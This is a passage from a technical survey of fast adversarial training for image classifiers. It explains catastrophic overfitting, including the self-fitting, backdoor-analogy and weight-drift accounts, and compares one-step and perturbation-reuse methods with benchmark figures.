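He et al. found that a collapsed ResNet-18 classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 75.9% of unaltered images. If the network had simply learned to treat FGSM perturbations as harmless noise, the two accuracies should be about the same. Their explanation, which they call self-fitting, is that the network can learn to recognize the correct label from the perturbation. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the gradient that determines the perturbation depends on that label.

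They tested it by giving the attack false labels. For example, a picture of a horse might get the random label "ship", and FGSM would then compute the perturbation that should make "ship" less likely. If the perturbation carried no information, the network would predict "ship" about 10% of the time by chance. A working attack would push the rate below 10%. After the collapse, the network's predictions matched the random labels up to about 40% of the time at a budget of 8/255 and more than 90% of the time at 16/255.

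Removing one of the 64 channels in the network's first layer cut accuracy on FGSM examples from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. The network therefore depended heavily on that channel to recognize FGSM examples. Removing the channel did not by itself restore robustness to PGD, but the network regained it for some epochs when training continued.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had described the perturbations after collapse as meaningless, because they no longer lined up with the injected patterns. This is compatible with the false-label result, since a perturbation can look like noise, bear no relation to the image's contents, and still encode a label that the network can detect. The false-label test rules out only the stronger claim that the perturbations contain no information.

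Self-fitting can also occur with multi-step attacks. At a budget of 16/255, He and colleagues saw collapses under multi-step PGD when the step size was 12/255 or more, and adding steps didn't prevent them. Training also collapsed when they started FGSM from the result of PGD-7, so a more adversarial starting point wasn't enough to prevent collapse.

### The backdoor account

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by treating catastrophic overfitting as a weak version of a technique that makes datasets "unlearnable". The technique adds label-dependent patterns to all the images, so that models learn the patterns instead of the contents. On this view, FGSM supplies the patterns in catastrophic overfitting. The technique is related to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a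 small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

Zhao and colleagues propose that part of the perturbation is the same for every image of a class. This is a stronger claim than self-fitting, because He and colleagues showed that each perturbation can encode a label, but the code could differ from image to image. To test their proposal, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages perturbations from resembling the average for their class. In FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, the penalty prevented the collapse and raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 14.76%.

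This evidence is indirect, because penalties based on quite different ideas also prevent collapse. Another of their measurements fits the account less well. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse, but their distributions overlapped completely afterwards. Strong class-wide triggers would be expected to make them more distinct. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation.

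A transfer experiment supports the analogy better. Collapsed networks had some unusually large weights, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. Zhao and colleagues then used the same penalty in ordinary training on an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 with class patterns of strength 6/255. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 10.05% to 86.48%, close to the 86.89% from adversarial training. With patterns of strength 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57%. The researchers suggest that networks can learn stronger patterns without unusually large weights.

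A more decisive test would extract the supposed trigger for a class, add it to new images, and see whether a collapsed network assigns them to that class. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work. The false-label test is good evidence that the perturbations carry labels, but the universal trigger is still a hypothesis.

### Tracking the weights through a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks at how the weights move and why further training doesn't bring them back, while the accounts above concern the images, the attack and the features the network uses. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and their running average (decay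 τ = 0.9995).

In the 100 batches after the last healthy checkpoint, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's perturbations and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Measured with checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD-10 throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. The network's batch normalization layers store statistics about typical activations, and statistics from the current weights don't suit the averaged ones. Pan therefore recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, the averaged model performed at chance level.

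The average is stable partly because it lags behind the weights. With τ = 0.9995, the latest 100 updates contribute only 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the average. Pan also examined 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed. In four of them, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did, and in the other seven it had not collapsed by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine.

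### A flat path in the training loss

To compare the two sets of weights, Pan moved gradually from the average w̄ to the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α rising from 0 to 1.

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the attacks at each value of α. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, so no barrier in the training loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones. On the paths after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with most of the drop coming after α passed 0.6 to 0.8.

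Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions where the training loss hardly changes. The gradient is almost zero in those directions, so random variation between batches can move the weights and training does little to move them back. Averaging the weights tends to cancel these random movements, which would keep the averaged weights robust.

This differs from the shortcut accounts, in which the network collapses because the collapse lowers its training loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a doubling of FGSM accuracy, which suggests that the drop in loss can be large. Two details of Pan's experiment may make it look smaller. The paths start from the averaged weights, not from the current weights just before the collapse, so they don't directly measure how the loss changed during training. Pan also trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads that share of the target probability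 over the classes and keeps the loss above roughly 1.5. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so even a large gain in accuracy changes the loss by a modest percentage.

Pan's theory allows for both kinds of movement. It requires that the drift have no persistent direction, and Pan reports that plain FGSM training violates this condition because its drift eventually moves the average too. We would expect a shortcut to pull the weights steadily towards the collapsed ones. The interpolation test therefore shows that the training loss does little to signal or prevent the move, but not that the weights drift purely by chance.

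### The warning before the fall

Example quality deteriorated before the model lost its robustness. Over the 200–300 batches before robust accuracy dropped, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Statistics computed once per epoch gave a warning of the collapse in only 3 of 11 earlier runs. A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was not a reliable sign either, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

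Teymourian and colleagues found a measure that gives a shorter warning but needs no PGD attack. It compares the input gradient before the FGSM step with the input gradient after it. The second gradient can be obtained during the weight update with almost no extra computation. In one run, the measure began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

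Weak attacks can fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the model. This would not happen in the one-dimensional example, because small steps easily reach its peak. But real loss surfaces have thousands of dimensions, and gradient masking can stall a short search. On a version of ImageNet with injected patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found collapsed models that withstood PGD attacks with more steps but failed under AutoAttack.

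The failure is also more gradual than the sudden fall in average accuracy suggests. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those initially classified robustly lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. The healthy model had tended to favour the correct class by a smaller margin on these images. In a second training run, images lost their robustness in a broadly similar order.

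### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's repair, called a guard, relies on the stability of the averaged weights. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images, which the protocol already does to select the best checkpoint. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its previous best, the program replaces the current weights with their running average and continues training. It resets the weights at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

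The threshold has to catch a collapse before it affects the average. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it dropped by at least 9.6 points. On one seed, final AutoAttack accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, and final accuracy was 7.94%.

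The guard needs an average that stays robust, so Pan combined the guard with a different one-step method. This method trains the model to classify the unaltered images and to give similar outputs for the unaltered and altered versions. One penalty applies to the difference in outputs for each image, and another to patterns that these differences share across the batch. Each update requires three forward passes. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the fastest strong one-step methods and about 2 for PGD training.

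With the guard, this method reached an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 over four seeds, with no collapses. Without it, two of the four seeds collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two averaged 50.67%. The guard therefore makes training more reliable but is not the source of the method's high accuracy.

All four guarded runs succeeded, but the evidence that the guard caused all of this improvement is limited. Only one of the runs triggered a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard finished normally with it even though no reset occurred, so that difference must have been due to chance. The guard also couldn't have detected that seed's earlier collapse, because validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while accuracy on test images fell. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

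A control experiment does suggest that the reset itself helps. On the seed that the guard rescued, resetting the weights at epoch 18 without any detection gave 49.99% AutoAttack accuracy, while replacing the reset with extra training on the base method's penalties gave 7.05%.

With plain FGSM training, the guard reached 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights without resets. When the number of resets was not limited, it made 68 in 100 epochs. Each reset returned the model to an average that was itself losing robustness. Continuously pulling the model towards the average did worse, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.00%.

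## Methods that keep one-step training stable

Resetting the weights repairs a collapse after it has begun. Most other remedies try to prevent collapse by changing where the attack starts, what loss the model minimizes, or how far the attack moves. A method that prevents collapse can still leave the model less robust than PGD training would, because each one-step attack falls short of the worst input in the perturbation budget.

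### Random starts and wider noise

FGSM-RS, the random-start version of FGSM that Wong and colleagues proposed, adds noise η to the image, takes one gradient step and clips the total change to the budget. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, widened the noise and dropped the clipping. Their method is N-FGSM:

FGSM-RS: x′ = x + Π(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))), with η between −ε and ε

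N-FGSM: x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with η between −k and k

FGSM-RS usually uses a step size α of 1.25ε, while N-FGSM usually uses α = ε and a noise limit k of 2ε. Neither method needs more passes or memory than plain FGSM.

Both columns below use a pixel with a value of 100, a budget of 8 and a positive gradient. In each, the noise happens to be five eighths of its maximum.

| Stage | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM |
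|---|---|---|
| Add noise | 100 + 5 = 105 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Take the gradient step | 105 + 10 = 115 | 110 + 8 = 118 |
| Clip to the budget | 108 | No clipping: 118 |
| Movement due to the gradient | 3 | 8 |

With a negative gradient, the pixel would end at 95 under FGSM-RS and at 102 under N-FGSM. The N-FGSM pixel would be brighter than the original even though the attack darkened it. De Jorge and colleagues accept this because they treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and the noisy image as the one under attack.

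Clipping undoes part of the gradient step whenever the noise and the gradient point the same way. If their signs are independent, the gradient moves a pixel by 6.9 on average in FGSM-RS and by 8 in N-FGSM. Clipping N-FGSM's wider noise would cut its average to 4 and make the examples more like random noise. De Jorge and colleagues found in training that clipping shortened the effective step and lowered robust accuracy, and that accuracy fell further as the noise grew.

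Larger steps need more noise to keep training stable. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and the noise level k set to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. Without noise, training collapsed even with large steps. Noise without a gradient step gave no significant robustness.

These results are hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation. The root-mean-square change to a pixel is about 7/255 in FGSM-RS and 12/255 in N-FGSM, yet N-FGSM is more stable. Teymourian and colleagues instead credit variety in perturbation size, which keeps the model from adapting to a single size. This is close to Wong and colleagues' original guess. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner experiment counted against that guess, but it used PGD, so it shows only that a good search can work without variety,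 and a one-step search may still need it.

N-FGSM's default settings fail in some cases. On SVHN at 12/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to 3ε. With WideResNet, they needed 4ε for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a smaller step for SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. The defaults also failed on PathMNIST, a nine-class dataset of small colon tissue images, where Teymourian and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 1.90%. Halving the step raised PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10.

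FGSM-RS mostly just prevents collapse, and only at modest budgets. N-FGSM also makes the examples somewhat stronger. When both methods trained successfully on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM had higher AutoAttack accuracy (43.95% against 42.48%) but lower accuracy on unaltered images (79.05% against 82.61%). Measures of example quality don't fully apply to N-FGSM, because its examples can lie outside the budget. For example, the pixel in the table, which changes by +18, would contribute a negative amount to FOSC.

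### Starting from an earlier perturbation

FGSM-PGI replaces η, the random noise in the FGSM-RS formula, with a perturbation from an earlier epoch. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes the method as storing each image's perturbation and using it as the starting point in the next epoch.

Over several epochs, FGSM-PGI's single steps add up to something like a multi-step attack, although the weights change between steps. This makes it the clearest case of a method that improves the search for adversarial examples while using only the compute of a single step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM solves the inner maximization better from starting points tailored to each image than from random ones. In You and Lee's tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FGSM-PGI reached 48.41% accuracy under AutoAttack,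 compared with 43.34% for FGSM-RS and 48.33% for ten-step PGD training.

The drawback of FGSM-PGI is that it needs more memory. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, it used 2.54 GB, while FGSM-RS used 1.39 GB. The difference is about the space needed to store two 32-bit numbers per pixel value, which fits Pan and Yao's description of a method that also accumulates past gradients. Storage grows with the dataset and the image size. For ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 117,000 training images, even one 32-bit number per pixel value would take about 70 GB, more than most graphics cards hold.

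### Penalizing changes in the gradient

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, leaves the attack alone and makes the loss surface straighter, so that one step is enough. It turns their gradient-alignment measure into a penalty added to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a two-pixel image has a gradient of (2, 1) before the noise is added and (1, 2) after, the cosine is 0.8 and the bracketed term is 0.2. Doubling either gradient would leave both values unchanged, because the cosine depends only on the gradients' directions.

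The penalty slows training because it contains input gradients, which must be differentiated again with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. The method prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at perturbation budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, and in runs of 200 epochs.

It is harder to transfer to new settings. De Jorge and colleagues had to adjust λ for every budget. With WideResNet on SVHN, they found no competitive value at budgets of 6/255 or above, and some or all runs there gave nearly the same answer for every image. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0 on PathMNIST, and PGD-10 accuracy never exceeded 9%.

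GradAlign improves example quality in one sense, since it changes the model to make the loss more nearly linear, which brings an FGSM step closer to the worst input. But the benefit is small when FGSM-RS is already working. In Teymourian and colleagues' 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both methods had an AutoAttack accuracy of about 42.5%. You and Lee trained for 100 epochs and found a larger gap, with 45.75% for GradAlign and 43.34% for FGSM-RS. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who proposed GradAlign, describe its main role as preventing collapse.

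ELLE, a later method, checks whether the loss is close to linear near an image without computing second derivatives. It computes the loss at two random points near the image and at a third point on the line between them, then penalizes the squared difference between the third loss and a straight-line estimate from the other two. The penalty can become very large, and Teymourian and colleagues saw it cause numerical overflow on WideResNet.

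### Penalizing changes in the output

NuAT trains the model to classify unaltered images correctly and to give similar outputs for the altered ones:

L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∗

The function f gives the model's outputs for a batch as a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The last term is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure how much the matrix stretches space in each of its main directions.

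This norm depends on the pattern of changes across the batch. Suppose the batch has two images and the model has two classes. If the attack changes the first class's score by 1 on both images, the difference matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and its nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If the attack instead changes the first score by 1 on one image and the second score by 1 on the other, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the norm is 2. The squared changes sum to 2 in both cases, but the penalty is higher when the outputs change in different ways on different images.

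Teymourian and colleagues count four forward passes per batch for NuAT, compared with two for FGSM, but no more backward passes. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) trained with NuAT reached 45.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 46.15% from PGD-10 training. NuAT therefore does more than avoid collapse, although the gain could come from its penalty rather than from better adversarial examples.

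The same settings were unreliable on other networks. On WideResNet, NuAT's accuracy was 29.37% under PGD-10 but only 7.13% under AutoAttack, a gap that suggests gradient masking. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 18.60% and varied widely between runs. You and Lee measured 47.70% on ResNet-18, but they kept the best checkpoint from each run, which can hide a late failure. De Jorge and colleagues also saw NuAT collapse at larger budgets. Combining its penalty with N-FGSM's noise prevented the collapse.

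### Removing the label

A collapsed network can identify the correct class from the perturbation, as He and colleagues found. According to Pan and Yao, LIET, a 2025 method, addresses this by removing label information during training. If the perturbation contains no label information, the network has to use the image itself to identify the class.

Leaving the correct label out of the attack's formula may not keep the perturbation from revealing it. The model's prediction is usually right on training images, so a perturbation computed from that prediction could reveal nearly the same information.

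In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET took about 37% longer to train than FGSM-RS and used almost the same amount of memory. Its three CIFAR-10 runs gave nearly identical robust accuracy, and none collapsed. Any improvement in example quality would come from reducing self-fitting in FGSM, since LIET is not designed to search for a higher loss. Runs at larger budgets, where self-fitting is stronger, would test LIET better.

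### Bounding the loss from above

You and Lee keep the attack of an existing method and replace the loss used to update the weights. Their quadratic upper bound relies on two properties of cross-entropy: it is convex in the model's class scores, and its curvature is at most ½ in any direction. Write Δ for the change that the attack causes in the scores, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of the unaltered image. Then

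L(f(x′), y) ≤ L(f(x), y) + Δ · g + ¼‖Δ‖²

Suppose the correct class has a score of 2, the only other class has a score of 0, and the attack changes both scores to 1. The loss on the unaltered image is 0.13. The gradient is (−0.12, 0.12) and Δ is (−1, 1), so the second term is 0.24, and the third term is ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.87, while the true loss on the altered image is 0.69.

Training on the bound penalizes any change in the scores, even one that leaves the answer correct. It requires an extra forward pass on the unaltered images, but computing g takes no backward pass because g equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The static version uses the bound in place of the loss throughout training, while the decreasing version lowers the bound's weight linearly to zero, which usually preserves more accuracy on unaltered images.

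The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent, and training time in hours:

| Attack used in training | Usual loss | Static bound | Decreasing bound | Time, usual loss | Time, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.34 | 38.48 | 39.31 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17 | 47.00 | 46.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.75 | 47.33 | 46.74 | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41 | 48.35 | 48.58 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
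| PGD, ten steps | 48.33 | 49.91 | 49.02 | 2.34 | 2.64 |

The bound holds for the perturbation that the attack found, not for the worst one in the budget, so it can be low even when the model is vulnerable in a high-loss region that the attack missed. This limits what the method can do for FGSM-RS, whose robust accuracy fell by four to five points. You and Lee give a similar explanation, that smoothing the loss around misleading examples can do further harm. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 84.32% to 71.13% with the static version. You and Lee selected the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, so this low figure may mean that the run collapsed early and the selected model was only partly trained.

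Adding the bound to N-FGSM or GradAlign raised accuracy by one to two points, and adding it to PGD raised accuracy by up to 1.6 points. The attack procedure is the same in each pair of runs, so the gains come from what the model learns from its examples, not from a better search. With FGSM-PGI, the bound barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack but raised it by about half a point under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

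### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the FGSM step. It starts from the slope of the loss along the direction of attack. Let p be the sign of the gradient before the step, let g and g′ be the gradients before and after it, and let α be the length of the step. The slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p · g′ at the end, so the fraction that remains is

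v = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

If the slope falls in a straight line from 1 to v over a distance of α, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − v)

For a quadratic loss, α* is the distance at which the loss peaks. The collapsed model in the previous section had a loss of 0.5 + 0.96t − 0.125t² at distance t. Its slope is 0.96 at the start and −1.04 after the full FGSM step of 8, so v is −1.08 and α* is 8/2.08 = 3.84, which is where the loss peaks. If v is 1 or more, the loss isn't bending downward, and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

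The training algorithm differs from this derivation in several ways:

1. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale (5.1/255), for stability.
2. It averages v over past batches, giving the newest batch a weight of 5%, and uses the result to set the limit for the next batch.
3. It caps the limit at 2ε.
4. For each pixel value, it draws a random step between zero and the limit, so the average step at the cap is ε.
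5. It adds this step to a random start, as in FGSM-RS, but doesn't clip the total to the budget.

Like Teymourian and colleagues' warning measure, g′ can be obtained during the weight update with almost no extra computation, so SORA needs no more passes than FGSM. The constant numerator makes the limit approximate. For the collapsed model above, the limit would be 5.1/2.08, or about 2.4, well short of the peak at 3.84. At a budget of 8/255, the limit drops below its cap of 16/255 only when v is less than 0.68. All images in a batch also share one limit, even if the loss bends much more sharply around some of them.

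On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limit stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so the curvature rule was almost inactive and SORA amounted to FGSM with random starts, random step lengths and no clipping. On PathMNIST the limit changed constantly, and removing the rule cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step lengths instead barely changed accuracy (45.35%). SORA thus improves the examples when the loss is strongly curved, by stopping the attack from overshooting.

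The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the constant in the numerator. Raising this constant from 0.02 to 0.05 on PathMNIST, with other settings unchanged, lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 19.90%. Teymourian and colleagues chose the constant using PathMNIST, so their results there are less independent than those on datasets where they did no tuning.

### Tests across perturbation budgets

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, all the methods tested, including plain FGSM, performed almost equally well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Larger budgets are harder partly because they magnify the error of FGSM's linear approximation, as in the earlier example of a collapsed model. The attack must also search a much larger region in one step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so doubling the budget multiplies the volume of the permitted region by 2³⁰⁷². Even two-step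 training with PGD-2 collapses at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM and GradAlign fell further behind PGD-10 training as the budget grew.

Results near the point of collapse can also depend on chance. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% robust accuracy while FGSM-RS reached 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier found that, at the same budget, FGSM-RS collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not.

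Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with N-FGSM and two other methods on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18 and three random seeds. ATAS is another adaptive method, which takes shorter steps on images with larger gradients and has to store information about every image. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixels on which their signs agree. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD-10, in percent:

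| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 48.22 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

(The PGD-10 figure for MultiGrad at 8/255 comes from the study's detailed results. Its comparison across budgets prints the AutoAttack accuracy, 43.33%, in that place.)

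At 4/255, the robust accuracies of N-FGSM, MultiGrad and SORA under PGD-10 are within half a point of one another. At 16/255, MultiGrad has collapsed and ATAS has nearly collapsed, while N-FGSM and SORA still work. SORA has the highest robust accuracy only at 4/255. It is about level with N-FGSM at 8/255 and 12/255, and 2.1 points behind at 16/255. SORA is more accurate than N-FGSM on unaltered images, and its lead grows from 0.5 points at the smallest budget to 6.5 at the largest.

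Part of that difference may come from settings, since two stable methods can differ simply because one uses stronger examples. Teymourian and colleagues strengthened SORA's examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by raising its cap from 1.5ε to 2.5ε. PGD-10 accuracy rose from 45.70% to 49.36%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.97% to 75.87%. The comparison across budgets also relies on PGD-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA and N-FGSM were again almost equal, at 43.83% and 43.95%.

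SORA also trailed N-FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With WideResNet, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM, though SORA was six points more accurate on unaltered images. SORA did better on ImageNet-100, with 18.56% compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM in a single run.

The largest gap between the two methods was on PathMNIST at 8/255, where SORA prevented the collapse. With PreActResNet-18, SORA reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. ELLE came close, with 34.60%, and beat SORA on SENet-18 by 39.88% to 34.76%. Multi-step training did better than both on PreActResNet-18. PGD-2 reached 40.84% with three pairs of passes per batch instead of SORA's two, and PGD-10 reached 50.70%.

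## Reusing perturbations and attacking fewer examples

One-step methods save computation by shortening the search for each adversarial example. Trainers can also keep a longer search and reuse earlier gradients, perturbations or activations, or attack only some of the images. Reuse makes the examples out of date, because the model has changed since the reused values were computed. The best-known methods of this kind, Free adversarial training, YOPO and ATTA, date from 2019, a year before AutoAttack, so their original evaluations used PGD and similar attacks.

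### One backward pass for two updates

PGD training uses only the input gradient in each attack step and only the weight gradient in the update, although one backward pass can supply both. Free adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues, uses both every time. It keeps the same batch for m replays, and each replay has three steps:

1. Run the batch forward and backward with the current perturbation δ added.
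2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move δ by the full budget ε along the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.

The next batch starts from the previous batch's final δ, even though the images are different. Teymourian and colleagues link this choice to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images.

The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 make 391 batches of 128. An ordinary epoch therefore needs 391 pairs of forward and backward passes, and a Free epoch with m = 8 needs 8 × 391 = 3,128. To compensate, Free training divides the number of epochs by eight, so 25 epochs of it need 78,200 pairs, the same as 200 epochs of ordinary training. PGD-7 training for 200 epochs needs eight times as many, or 625,600.

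The examples are weaker than those from a complete PGD-7 search. Over the eight replays, the weights train on perturbations that have had zero to seven steps on the current images, 3.5 on average. Each step also uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update. The steps are also coarse, because δ starts at zero and moves by ε, so each pixel's change is always −ε, 0 or ε. On the two-pixel image from the first section, with the weights held fixed, the search would move from (0, 0) to (8, 8) and then alternate between (8, 0), where the loss is 1.68, and (8, 8), where it is 1.36. The worst-case loss is 1.72.

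Despite this, a WideResNet trained with m = 8 reached 46.82% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.84% for PGD-7 training, and took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.92%. Free training did less well on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 had 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 36.3% for PGD-2 training, which took 3.5 times as long. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 reached 36.0% and still took less time than PGD-2 training of the ResNet-50.

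Free training takes about as long as ordinary training only if the ordinary run is long. Wong and colleagues point out that Free training took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training can finish in minutes.

Raising the test attack from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered the m = 8 model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, so its score doesn't come from stopping the attack too early. Pan and Yao include Free training in their benchmark, which the next section covers. As recently as 2025, *Defense That Attacks* used the method to train its robust models.

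### Attacking through the first layer

YOPO, short for "you only propagate once", reuses most of each gradient instead. Let f₀ be the network's first layer and p the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = p · ∂f₀/∂x

Computing p takes a pass through the whole network, but the second factor involves only the first layer. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore computes p and holds it fixed for several attack steps. YOPO-m-n computes p m times and takes n steps with each value, so YOPO-5-3 takes 15 steps using about five full forward and backward passes. YOPO adds up the weight gradients from all m stages and updates the weights once per batch. Free training is almost the same as YOPO-m-1, except that it updates the weights after every replay.

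A fixed p becomes less accurate with each step. If the first layer is linear, as a plain convolution is, the second factor doesn't change either, so all n steps go in the same direction. YOPO-5-3 with a step size of 2/255 then amounts to five steps of 6/255, which can overshoot a peak in the loss. In the experiments, relying too heavily on old values of p reduced robustness. On a WideResNet, YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both took 15 steps, but YOPO-3-5 reached only 43.04% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

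PGD-10 training reached 47.04% on the same network and took 2,713 minutes, 5.7 times as long as YOPO-5-3's 476. However, the PGD run lasted 105 epochs and the YOPO run 40. An epoch took 25.8 minutes with PGD and 11.9 with YOPO, so YOPO's speedup combines a factor of 2.2 from faster epochs with a factor of 2.6 from running fewer of them. YOPO may need fewer epochs because every full pass contributes to the weight update, but a PGD run of 40 epochs would have been a fairer comparison.

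YOPO has also been unreliable when combined with TRADES. Zhang and colleagues reported that YOPO-3-4 gave a small gain in robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 variant. But in *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried YOPO-2-5 on a WideResNet and measured 46.60% under PGD-20, ten points below plain TRADES and a large enough drop to be convincing without AutoAttack.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

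ATTA, from *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), stores each image's perturbation and continues the attack from it in the next epoch, as FGSM-PGI later did. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that weights change little between neighbouring epochs, so the decision boundaries stay similar and old perturbations keep working. They attacked models saved in the three epochs before a target model and tested the resulting examples on the target. The errors and the loss carried over almost fully, with transfer ratios above 0.93. Examples made on models trained from other random seeds transferred less well.

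Perturbations can therefore get stronger over several epochs. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs produced as high a loss as a fresh PGD-12 attack.

Data augmentation complicates this, because random crops and flips shift the image relative to its stored perturbation. ATTA keeps the perturbation on a padded version of the image and reverses each transformation after the attack. For example, if a crop starts at row 2, column 5 of the padded image, ATTA stores the perturbation for the crop's pixel at row 10, column 10 at row 12, column 15 of the padded image. If the next crop starts at row 4, column 4, the same perturbation appears at row 8, column 11 of that crop, over the same part of the photograph. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 50.96% with this correction, 42.55% without it, and 41.64% with augmentation turned off.

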